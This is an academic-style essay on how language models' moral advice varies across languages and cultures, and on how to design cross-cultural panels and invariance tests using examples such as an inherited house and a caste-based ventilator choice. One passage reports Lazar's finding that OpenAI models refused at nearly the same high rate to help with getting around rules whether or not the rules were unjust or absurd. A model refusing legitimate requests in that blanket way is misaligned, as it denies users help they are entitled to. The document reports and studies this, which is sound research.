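Studies that change only the language can't show what happens when a user also mentions a country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, varied language and country separately. He asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and had two other models rate how individualist the advice was on a scale of 1 to 5. When the user had named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, the two models can't both be moving towards the same people's values. However, the differences are so small that neither would be statistically significant under the stricter threshold normally used when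 testing three models at once.

Survey answers on divorce, religion and authority made Japan the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States, but all three models gave advice for Japan that was more group-oriented than those answers predicted. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan. That is plausible, but the surveys didn't ask about the dilemmas themselves. The study compared advice on arranged marriage with survey answers about divorce, and someone in Japan could be relaxed about divorce and still expect a daughter to listen to her parents.

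Stereotypes also seem to affect models that are given a persona. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 short descriptions such as "You are a progressive person" before each of 10,000 car dilemmas. The personas formed seven contrasting pairs, including old and young, and Eastern and Western nationalities. The researchers then compared the gap between the choices of the two personas in each pair with the gap between the choices of the corresponding groups of people.

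The personas generally differed from one another more than the people did, most of all on politics. Progressive visitors to the Moral Machine, like the other groups, tended to spare people of higher status, but GPT-4o preferred those of lower status when it played a progressive. These models are old, and newer ones may exaggerate less. But the three-part check looks at the direction of a shift and not its size, so a model could pass it by moving the way local people lean and still end up far beyond them.

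*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that uses the differences between personas instead of relying on any one of them. Each country is represented by four personas based on the World Values Survey: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus one for the country as a whole. The model judges a dilemma as each persona, and the method moves the model's usual answer towards the average of the four.

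The method is designed to move less when the personas disagree. If the ideal move is *d*, and the personas' answers vary around the country's true preference with variance *v*, the best fraction of the average move to make is *d*² / (*d*² + *v*/4). With *d* = 1, that fraction is 0.8 if *v* is 1 and 0.5 if *v* is 4. In practice *d* is unknown, so the method approximates this fraction. It searches twice for a small improvement on the personas' average and keeps less of the improvement when the two searches disagree. It also pulls each answer towards the average of its earlier answers for the same country.

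Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven models on MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries. The method reduced misalignment by 10% to 24% in six of the models and by 3% in the smallest. Describing the country's values in a paragraph made almost no difference in the one model where they tried it (0.452 against 0.454).

Much of the improvement probably comes from making the answers less extreme, which lowers the misalignment score whether or not the answers suit the country. Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment fell by 21%, for example, but the relative strength of its six preferences remained unrelated to people's. Neither disagreement nor culture seems to explain most of the improvement. Removing the step that depends on disagreement made the results very slightly better in all seven models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the whole method lowered misalignment by about 0.09, and using personas from a random country or the most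 distant one shrank that improvement by at most 0.003. On a larger model, the improvement shrank by about 0.02.

### Do the reasons change too?

To look for local moral concepts in models' explanations, Farid and colleagues had a second model rate how far each explanation by Qwen3.5-27B relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most prominent in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties came first. Appeals to God's commands made up no more than 3% in any language, including Arabic. The models' choices also had little connection with the values of the native speakers who judged the same dilemmas. A concern with care, for instance, did not predict the choices in any of the six languages.

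They conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts but doesn't adapt its moral concepts to the local culture. They also traced phrases in another model's explanations to its public training data. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer (89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish), so the model used similar concepts across languages even though it had plenty of local text to draw on.

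This is good evidence that the models weren't drawing on separate moral traditions, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. A model might explain in Korean that contradicting a senior colleague would humiliate him and damage Lena's career. A rater would probably call this reasoning about consequences utilitarian, but the consequences depend on how people in a Korean office would react. To detect such adaptation, researchers would have to record which facts an explanation uses as well as which theory it resembles.

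### Checking one changed verdict

One example from Farid and colleagues gives both the verdicts and the reasons. Someone used to exercise with a trainer but stopped because she is taking a break after overworking herself. Asked whether this is a reasonable explanation, a model said yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and no in Arabic. (It gave no usable answer in Hindi.)

To check the direction of the shift, a researcher would need to know what Arabic speakers think of the case. The only human label comes from the original English benchmark, where the explanation is labeled reasonable. Arabic speakers have no obvious reason to object to it, but no survey of them has been reported. There is also no evidence that the shift is stable, because this is only one story. The researcher would need to try others, such as stories about a piano teacher with a broken wrist or a tutor on sick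 leave, and word each of them in several ways.

The Arabic verdict is much more likely to be an error than an adaptation, because the reason given for it supports the opposite verdict. The model called the decision to stop unreasonable, but its reason was that the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. In Russian, the model also suggested that the trainer might be ineffective, but it accepted the explanation. If the Arabic reason had been that a client should stay loyal to a trainer who falls ill, it would at least have been worth asking Arabic speakers whether they agreed.

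## Whose judgments of relevance should count

The Arabic verdict about the trainer contradicted its own reason, so we can call it a mistake without choosing between Arabic speakers' morality and anyone else's. It is harder to decide whether a verdict is mistaken when the reason supports it. Suppose Sara, who is 40, and her cousin Adam have each inherited half of an empty house. She wants to sell it, he wants to keep it, and neither needs the money. In one version Adam is also 40, and a model's advice to Sara is to press for a sale. In the other he is 75, and the model's advice is to wait until he is ready, on the grounds that people should respect the wishes of their elders. Is this change in advice an error?

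Unlike Sara's question, this one would be easy for most people. Two patients with the same chance of recovery need a hospital's last ventilator, and a model gives it to the one from the higher caste. If the patients swap castes, the model chooses the other patient. A good account of whose judgment counts should explain why the model is wrong to change its choice, preferably without implying that every family that listens to its elders is also wrong.

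### Moral argument instead of a vote

Perhaps nobody's judgments should count. On this view, whether Adam's age bears on what Sara should do depends on the reasons for and against deferring to him, and a survey only records which reasons people find convincing. The main argument for this, which Gabriel (2020) gives in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, is that studying what people do or believe can't establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. If majority opinion settled the matter, the first people to oppose slavery in a slave-owning society would have been wrong until most people agreed with them, and nobody could have had a good reason to join them.

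Human rights make this view more definite. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants everyone the right to life without distinction of sex or birth, which counts against the caste ranking however many people approve of it. The Declaration doesn't settle Sara's question, because she and Adam keep their shares of the house whatever the model advises. Answering her question requires weighing gratitude towards older relatives, and the fact that Adam has fewer years left to enjoy the house, against Sara's equal share in it. Two careful people could weigh these differently, and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

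Settling by argument whose judgments count requires someone to run the argument and decide who won. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, opposes trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He argues that each major theory, at least in Western philosophy, has deeply counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Even someone who had found the truth couldn't prove it to everyone, because reasonable people hold conflicting views about value, as the political philosopher John Rawls emphasised. An AI system built on one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it.

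Some philosophers doubt that there is a moral truth to find. In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that differences in moral codes are better explained by differences in how people live than by most societies perceiving moral facts badly. Defenders of moral truth usually reply that much disagreement comes from ignorance, self-interest or muddled thinking, and would disappear without them. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, who call these "defusing explanations", doubt that they cover every case. In one of their examples, white Southerners in the United States are more accepting of violence in response to an insult than Northerners are, but don't seem worse informed or less rational.

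Still, one can rely on moral argument without a complete theory. Nearly any theory supports a strong case against ranking patients by caste, but there is no similarly broad support for or against deferring to Adam. A tester could keep the ventilator pair and drop the house pair, which would impose very little on anyone. But the test would then leave out everything that argument hasn't settled, including much of ordinary family life.

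### The community where people use the model

Family life depends largely on local expectations, which is a reason to ask the community where people use the model what it considers morally relevant. Its members have some claim to live by their own norms, and they know what an action means locally. Pressing an older cousin to sell may be an ordinary negotiation in one town and an insult in another.

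Gabriel finds this appealing because people who live under principles they have endorsed largely avoid having someone else's values imposed on them. Americans already judge algorithms this way when they criticise parole recommendation software for departing from the principles of their own justice system. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, add that a metric with a single correct answer penalises culturally valid variation. For example, Korean professionals often begin an email to a superior with a remark about the season, which a scorer used to English emails might mark down as padding.

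By this standard, the model's advice to Sara is right in a community that defers to elders and wrong in one that doesn't. But the standard would also make the caste ranking right wherever most people supported it. Gabriel denies that every society's idea of justice is permissible, or that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI is used there. He also thinks local standards wouldn't prevent conflict between societies with different but decent moral views, and that advanced AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions.

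Members of a community also disagree with each other. Oh and colleagues discuss ChatGPT's tendency to frame gun control in terms of individual liberty, which seems very American, although many Americans put public safety first. In her 1997 book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues more generally that a culture is not a unified whole with one moral outlook, and that outsiders who describe what "the culture" believes often repeat an interpretation that some of its members hold and others contest.

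In 1935, a Hindu reform group in Lahore invited B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an "Untouchable" caste, to give a speech against caste. The group cancelled the event after reading his text, and he published it himself in 1936 as *Annihilation of Caste*. So even a panel made up of reformers could have left out his view.

Counting everyone's vote doesn't fully solve this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that the combined judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent. Suppose three people from Sara's community consider her case.

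| Person | Elders' wishes count for more in family matters | Selling this house is a family matter | Adam's wishes count for more here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Nina | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A tester would therefore count Adam's age as relevant if they asked about the principles, but as irrelevant if they asked about the case.

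Defenders of local judgment can reply that a community should listen to its dissenters and that its authority has limits. Oh and colleagues say that recognising cultural differences doesn't mean accepting every norm uncritically, and Gabriel requires a society's principles to have the right kind of support. These conditions are sensible, but a local majority can't justify them, since they are meant to overrule some local majorities.

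### The people whom the decision affects

A model's advice can affect people other than its user. Adam never sees Sara's conversation, and the patients don't write the hospital's prompt. The people harmed by the advice have the strongest claim to a justification, but the user may benefit from ignoring them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) therefore argues that AI systems need to embody principles that are widely endorsed by the people the systems affect. On this view, patients from lower castes have a say in who gets the ventilator, no matter who runs the hospital.

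In the family dispute, asking the people affected may only reproduce the disagreement, since Adam gains from deference and Sara loses by it. Acceptance is also not always a sign of agreement. Some of the Druze women who thought a wife should give in to her husband also thought his demand unfair and expected violence if she refused.

One approach is to ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know whom it would favour. Rawls imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their position in society and their own moral beliefs. Gabriel applies the idea to AI. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control, and that they might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from it and those who lose out.

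A rule of deference to elders looks fairly good from behind the veil of ignorance, because everyone who lives long enough becomes an elder. In the 1980s the philosopher Norman Daniels used this fact to argue that treating age groups differently is unlike treating races or sexes differently. If deference begins at 65, someone who becomes an adult at 20 and dies at 85 defers for 45 years and receives deference for 20, as does everyone else with the same lifespan. Under a caste rule, some people defer to others for life.

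The bargain fails people who defer to their elders but die at 50, before others defer to them, and generations that defer to their parents and then see the custom disappear. People behind the veil might therefore prefer a weak form of the rule, in which Sara owes Adam patience but doesn't have to give him a veto. They would have no comparable reason to risk being the patient whom the hospital turns away because of caste.

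### What every major tradition accepts

Rawls also thought that people who disagree about religion and philosophy could agree on principles for a limited purpose, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel considers human rights a promising candidate for such a consensus on AI, because supporters have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Some people value these rights because they think human life is sacred, and others because they see the rights as part of a contract between citizen and state.

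The design of an invariance test depends on whether traditions must agree that a feature is relevant or that it is irrelevant. If a model may use only features that all traditions consider relevant, it should probably ignore Adam's age. If a tester may penalise a model only for using features that all traditions consider irrelevant, the tester has to drop the house pair. The rule for testers seems more appropriate here, because a tester who marks the flip as an error makes a claim about every user, while the model is advising one.

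Traditions agree more readily about principles than about cases. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse found that societies consistently praise both deferring to superiors and dividing goods fairly, but this doesn't settle what someone should do when the two conflict. Gabriel describes a similar problem in AI ethics, where an analysis of 84 codes found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed considerably over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented among the codes.

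Human rights that have wide support, such as protection from violence, give little guidance on most everyday decisions, while those that give more guidance, such as a right to goods like health care, have less support. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus on AI "may be premature". He thinks a real consensus would have to be intercultural and specific enough to guide action, and people would have to keep endorsing it after seeing it in practice.

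A consensus could also be wrong. For much of history, most major traditions gave men authority over women, and a tester who relied on their agreement couldn't have objected. Rawlsians can reply that the search for agreement starts from the premise that people are free and equal. That premise rules out ranking people by caste or sex, whatever the traditions have said. Someone who rejects equality will complain that the result was fixed in advance. A defender of Rawls can accept that and answer that an agreement among people who don't regard one another as equals wouldn't be worth much.

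*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) includes a prompt with a related scoring rule. On issues that divide countries, cultures or groups, a good answer must stay neutral and cover several mainstream viewpoints. A model following this rule would tell Sara that some families would expect her to wait and others wouldn't, which may well be the most useful answer. But if the model has to draft her letter to Adam, the letter must either ask for a sale or not. The rule could also leave out someone like Ambedkar, because it requires only "mainstream" viewpoints.

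### The developer's published principles

A developer can also publish its own principles and invite people to judge its models by them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), more capable and widely used AI needs a clear public framework for its behaviour, and the Model Spec is the company's attempt at one. The best argument for relying on such a document is that the developer has to make these choices anyway when it trains the model, and publishing them lets outsiders predict what the model will do, object to it and notice when the company breaks its own rules.

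OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

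Several of these values bear on Sara's question. In Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms, so Adam's position and the family's customs both matter. Human agency means helping Sara make her own decision. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, but allows it to raise things the person might later regret overlooking.

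On the most natural reading, the model should mention that Adam may expect deference, if there are signs that this family cares about it, and leave the decision to Sara. Telling her to wait would go too far unless she had indicated that she shares the custom. The ventilator case is harder than it may seem. Minimising harm doesn't by itself favour either patient, since one of them will go without. Equality isn't one of the five values, so the argument against using caste would have to come from the Spec's more detailed rules or from the law.

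Critics can object that publishing a principle doesn't give a company the authority to decide what is morally relevant for everyone else. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes "moral compression", in which a company turns varied moral languages and disagreements into portable principles, labels or scores. This makes training possible, but it also builds in many of the company's judgments before any user can object.

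In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar reports that his group asked models for help in getting around rules, some of them unjust or absurd. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. Lazar attributes this to OpenAI's Spec at the time, which he thinks made the models too submissive to authority. If he is right, the Spec had settled how much an authority's say-so should count, a question on which societies differ.

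Mowshowitz objects instead that the five values, though good, often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help a model with difficult cases. OpenAI also says its current models don't fully reflect the revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

A tester who uses the Spec as the standard learns only whether the model follows its developer's principles. The developer can fairly reply that every model reflects somebody's values, and that it is better to have them in a document that people can criticise. That is a good reason to want a Spec, but it doesn't show that the Spec is right about elders.

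### When a common view is defensible

All of these answers need a way to tell a defensible view from a merely common one. The distinction makes most sense to a pluralist. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes value pluralism as accepting that several conflicting values can each be legitimate. It contrasts this with monism, which holds that there is one ultimate moral truth, and relativism, which denies that there can be shared standards. Without shared standards, a relativist couldn't call any society's view indefensible. A pluralist who wants to do so has to explain what those standards are.

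One reasonable standard is that a view should survive the correction of factual errors. If people defer to Adam only because they think older people are better at predicting house prices, and they aren't, the deference loses its basis. Deference out of gratitude would survive that correction. Some defences of caste rest on claims that evidence can refute, such as the claim that people from lower castes are less intelligent. Others rest on beliefs about how people behaved in past lives, which experiments are unlikely to correct.

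Moody-Adams also argues that people often avoid learning what is wrong with the practices they take part in, which she calls "affected ignorance". A factual error can therefore last for centuries without serious examination, so the age of a belief is poor evidence that it would survive correction.

A more demanding standard requires that the people a view disadvantages could accept it. This resembles T. M. Scanlon's theory that moral principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Sara loses some time, but she can hope for similar consideration when she is old. The patient from the lower caste loses a chance to live because of their birth and can expect nothing in return.

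Surveys can help to apply this standard if they are interpreted carefully. Men who used the Moral Machine tended to spare women, so they seemed to accept a rule that put women's lives ahead of their own. But when Bigman and Gray gave Americans and Britons the option of equal treatment, nearly all of them chose it. People may appear to accept a ranking only because the survey offers no alternative.

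An actual objection shows that a view fails only if the objection is reasonable, since even thieves object to punishment. People who believe in caste will probably say that objections to it are unreasonable, and no procedure can completely remove this circularity. But it helps to ask people at the bottom of a ranking whether they accept it, in conditions where they can safely say no, and to look for dissent that others have tried to suppress. When people stay quiet because of threats, their silence isn't evidence that they accept the rule.

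A defensible view also has to apply evenly. If the model defers to Adam at 75 but not to a female cousin of the same age, it is probably responding to sex as well as age. A tester can check this by changing Adam's sex and running both versions again. It would be just as suspicious if the model stopped deferring when the elder was poor.

Applying a view evenly is not enough to make it defensible, since a hospital could consistently rank patients by caste. The philosopher R. M. Hare described a "fanatic", a Nazi so committed to his ideal that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. The fanatic is consistent, but his principle is indefensible because his victims have every reason to reject it, however sincerely he would accept it in their place.

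These standards apply to each use of a feature, not to the feature itself. Daniels's point about ageing might support giving the ventilator to a younger patient, who has not yet had as many years as the older one. But the older patient has a much stronger objection than Sara does, because death, unlike waiting for a house sale, is irreversible. Using a feature seems to require a better justification when the person it disadvantages has more to lose, so someone could defend deference to Adam and still reject choosing patients by age.

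### Evaluating models without a single right answer

Most research on models' moral judgment leaves little room for defensible differences. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts, and only ten checked whether verdicts fell within acceptable moral bounds. Almost all the theoretical frameworks came from Western philosophy and psychology. Exceptions included one paper that drew on ancient Sanskrit tales and another on Chinese culture.

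In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the "problem of pluralism". According to UAB Reporter (2026), they want testers to be able to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant features of each test question. For example, planning a surprise party can excuse lying to one's spouse, but the day of the week can't. They don't think a clever test can solve the problem of pluralism, and suggest that solving it may take a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations.

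Under such evaluations, the advice to Sara could count as correct in one place and mistaken in another. The evaluations would also need some limit that applies everywhere, since people who accept caste could write a culturally specific test that the ventilator choice would pass.

Except in extreme cases, Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether a model behaves like a reasonable person instead of looking for a single right answer. Such a person reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes reasonable mistakes. This standard is meant to support cooperation, since people who disagree with a reasonable agent can still predict how it will respond to their reasons and trust it to act on reasons it has endorsed.

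This is a better target than matching a majority, but it still requires judgments of relevance. Someone has to decide whether Sara's two situations are morally similar before calling the model inconsistent. Someone also has to set the acceptable range. Lazar describes it as what is socially acceptable, starting from the idea that liberal democracies presuppose considerable disagreement about deep moral questions. People who don't live in a liberal democracy, or don't want to, may ask why that standard should apply to them.

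Their most useful proposal for contested features is "reasonable steerability", meaning that users or communities can guide a model towards their own moral views within commonsense bounds. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested steerability. A tester could give the model both versions of Sara's question twice, once after she explains that her family puts its elders first and once after she explains that it treats all adult owners alike. A steerable model should give more weight to the older Adam's wishes only in the family that puts elders first, so the tester wouldn't have to decide which family is right.

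For the ventilator pair, the tester should expect the opposite. The patients' castes should make no difference, whether the tester tells the model that the hospital's community ranks people by caste or that it treats them equally. Common sense can't fully justify that limit, because in some places people have considered it common sense to rank by caste. The better justification is that the patient who would go without the ventilator has no good reason to accept the ranking, even if others accept it.

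## How to build a panel that detects cultural disagreement

A tester who wants to penalise a model for the ventilator pair but not for the house pair must first find out which features people disagree about. Nobody seems to have done this with panels from several cultures, but researchers in related fields have tried most of the steps: choosing populations, recruiting people from each, wording and translating the questions, setting a threshold, combining the answers and labelling the item.

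### Choosing and recruiting the panellists

Which populations to include depends on the feature being tested. To find out whether cultures disagree about the relevance of the colleague's age in the pair about Lena, a tester should include places where earlier research suggests strong deference to elders. For a pair that contrasts an accident with a deliberate act, communities like those on Yasawa would be a better choice. A fixed list of eight countries chosen for convenience could miss both disagreements.

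For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Their recruitment platform, Prolific, could match samples to a census only in the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people.

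*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. The study recruited more than 500 people from each of eight regions. Because older people do less of this kind of online work, it aimed for at least 15% of each region's raters to be 50 or older, but reached only 10% in sub-Saharan Africa.

Both projects took only people who could read and write English, which excluded anyone who speaks only Hindi or Swahili. Like the Moral Machine's sample of visitors, a moral panel recruited this way would probably understate the differences between countries. The tester would then classify too many features as morally irrelevant. To avoid this, the tester needs to work in local languages and, in some places, in person.

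### Asking about the feature and about the verdicts

Panellists should answer one question about relevance, such as "Should it make any difference to your judgment that the colleague is elderly?", and one that asks for a verdict on a single version of the case, such as "Was Lena wrong to contradict him?"

The answers can disagree in either direction. Someone may think age matters a little but not enough to make Lena's remark wrong, so their verdict stays the same. Someone else may insist that age makes no difference and still judge her more harshly when the colleague is old, much as visitors to the Moral Machine did with social status. Kirk and colleagues also found that the qualities participants said in a survey they valued in a model's answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Features of the task may explain part of this gap.

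The label on a pair should depend on panellists' answers to the relevance question, because the panel's job is to say what ought to matter. Their verdicts are a useful check on those answers. If most panellists call age irrelevant but their verdicts still change with it, they may have a bias they would reject. Or the story may make the elderly colleague sound frail as well as old, in which case the tester should rewrite it.

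Panellists should give their verdicts before answering any questions about age, since those questions would reveal what the study is about. Each panellist should read only one version of the story before giving a verdict, either the one where Lena contradicts an equal or the one where she contradicts an elder, because someone who sees both may make the two answers match. This design needs a lot of people. Suppose ten people from one culture read each version, and three say Lena was wrong to contradict an equal while seven say she was wrong to contradict an elder. The gap is 40 percentage points, and the margin of error is also about 40 points. With 100 readers per version, the margin falls to about 13 points.

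A yes-or-no question about relevance is safer than a rating scale. Oh and colleagues cite research that found Chinese and Japanese raters favoured the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given, so half the panel should respond to the statement that age "should matter" and the other half to the statement that it "should make no difference". Asking some panellists to explain their answers helps check whether the question measures the same thing in each culture (measurement equivalence).

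An "I don't understand" button is of limited help in identifying confused raters. In D3CODE, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe used it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region around China, even though every comment was in English. Raters in the latter two regions may have been less willing to admit confusion.

Davani and colleagues checked attention by mixing five "undeniably non-offensive" items into each set of 40 and excluding anyone who failed one. On a moral panel, a check like this could exclude an attentive person who disagrees with the expected answer. A factual question, such as whether the colleague was older than Lena, avoids this problem.

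### How pooling hides a group

Suppose 100 people answer the relevance question about Lena's colleague, and the tester certifies a feature as irrelevant if at least 80% say it should not matter.

| Group | Panellists | Say age should not matter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Pooled | 100 | 84 | 84% |

The pair passes when the panel is pooled. If the tester applies the 80% threshold within each group instead, the pair fails because B's figure is only 40%. With these opinions, the pooled figure would fall below 80% only if people from B made up more than 27% of the panel, so the result depends on whom the tester recruits as well as on what people think.

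B's figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 people. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 61%. The tester therefore can't say whether most people in B consider age irrelevant. But the true share is very unlikely to be as high as 80%, because a random sample of 20 would then include eight or fewer people who consider age irrelevant only about once in 10,000 tries.

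Groups near the threshold are harder to classify. If 85% of a population think a feature is irrelevant, a sample of 20 will still fall short of 80% about one time in six. With eight such populations, the chance that at least one sample falls short is 78%. A strict rule with small groups would label many pairs contested by chance. The tester should label a pair only when each group's result is clearly on one side of the threshold, and otherwise recruit more people.

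In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 randomly drawn Americans choose one model for everybody, then checked how well the choice suited different people. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the population as a whole better than when the 100 were representative, but it suited people who weren't white less well. Someone comparing only the overall averages would have preferred the all-white panel.

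The project also found regional differences in which models people liked. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret, because even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings and participants chose their own topics. A moral panel would remove the differences in topic, because everyone would judge the same pairs.

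In D3CODE, people from different regions judged the same comments, but a comment could have as few as three raters per region, so two people could determine a region's majority. Davani and colleagues list comments that split the eight regions four against four, including one about transgender athletes. These examples are weak evidence of regional disagreement, because chance alone would produce such a split 27% of the time if opinion were evenly divided within every region.

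Across the whole dataset, raters in six of the eight regions agreed with one another significantly more than with people elsewhere. The contrast was greatest in sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with people elsewhere, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. So region made some difference, but people within a region also disagreed a great deal, partly because the researchers chose many of the comments because they had divided earlier raters.

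### What consensus theory can detect

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a mathematical method for anthropologists to decide whether people who give different answers share a culture. The method, now called cultural consensus theory, uses only the pattern of agreement between people to estimate both the shared answers and how well each person knows them.

For yes-or-no questions, the theory assumes that each question has one answer that is correct within the culture, and that people answer independently. A person knows the answer with probability *D*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. Two people both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they always match. The rest of the time they match by luck half the time. Their rate of matching is therefore

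*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + ½(1 − *D*₁*D*₂), which rearranges to 2*M* − 1 = *D*₁*D*₂.

If two people give the same answer to a proportion *M* of the questions, 2*M* − 1 is their agreement corrected for guessing, which equals the product of their competences. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 70% of questions, Ana and Carl on 74%, and Ben and Carl on 65%. The products are then 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30, and the only competences that fit are 0.8 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.6 for Carl. The researcher can calculate these without an answer key, then infer the key by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

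With a larger group, the corrected agreements fill a table with a row and a column for each person. If everyone relies on the same answer key, a single factor, competence, explains nearly all of the table. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much that factor explains, should then be several times the second, and researchers often require a ratio above 3. Everyone's loading, or score on the factor, should also be positive.

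| People and questions | First eigenvalue ÷ second | Negative loadings | One shared answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 Californian students, general knowledge | 5.1 | None | Yes |
| Guatemalans, which diseases are contagious | 8.6 | None | Yes |
| Guatemalans, which diseases need hot or cold medicine | 1.2 | 11 of 23 people | No |
| US senators, 19 votes on union issues | 25 | More than half | No |

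A sharply divided panel can still have a high ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) analysed senators' votes, where the ratio was 25. Two parties that vote against each other produce one dominant factor, as a united group does, but the two parties' loadings on it have opposite signs. A tester who looked only at the ratio would mistake the senators for a united group.

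The theory can fail in the same way as pooling. In the earlier example, cultures A and B agreed about 160 of the 200 pairs and disagreed about 40. If everyone answers exactly as their culture does, a person from A and a person from B match on 80% of pairs, for a corrected agreement of 0.6. With 80 people from A and 20 from B, the first eigenvalue is 7.6 times the second and every loading is positive. These results would pass the usual test for one shared answer key, even though the two cultures disagree about every pair that involves contradicting an elder. The tester should therefore analyse the pairs for each feature separately. For those 40 pairs alone, the corrected agreement between the cultures is −1, which makes the division obvious.

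The method also identifies shared beliefs whether or not they are correct, so a moral consensus it finds can be wrong. On the general-knowledge test, it recovered the correct answers to 39 of the 40 questions, but it got the other one wrong because most students believed that an actor called Burton was the star of *Spartacus*.

"Competence" is a misleading word on a moral panel, where it means agreement with the majority. Someone who rejected caste in a community that accepted it would get a low score, and the method would give their answer less weight. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) points out that scores can also vary when people don't really differ. The tester should use the method to look for disagreement but count every panellist equally when labelling a pair.

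Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle most yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. This doesn't justify a moral panel of nine, because the calculation assumes a single answer key, and the panel has to test that assumption.

Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys. Mueller and Veinott sorted the Guatemalans into two groups, which agreed about how to treat roughly half the diseases. For most of the rest, one group tended to recommend hot treatments for contagious diseases and cold treatments for non-contagious ones, while the other group tended to recommend the reverse. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) presents a similar method for answers on a continuous scale. These methods can find groups that the tester didn't know to look for.

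### Estimating a feature's weight in each group

Consensus theory can show that a panel is divided, but not how much a feature changes people's verdicts. A multilevel model does this by estimating the effect of the feature in each group, while allowing for the fact that some people and some stories attract harsher verdicts. For two cultures it looks like this:

log-odds of "wrong" = *a* + *bE* + *cG* + *d*(*E* × *G*) + person + story

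Here *E* is 1 if the colleague is elderly and 0 otherwise, and *G* is 1 for panellists from B and 0 for those from A. The effect of age in A is *b*. The feature-by-culture term, *d*, is the extra effect of age in B.

| Culture | Wrong to contradict an equal | Wrong to contradict an elder | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 32% | 1.1 |
| B | 30% | 70% | 5.4 |

In this invented example, *d* is large. If people in B had instead called both acts wrong 60% of the time, *c* would be large and *d* would be close to zero. Only *d* is relevant to whether the pair is contested.

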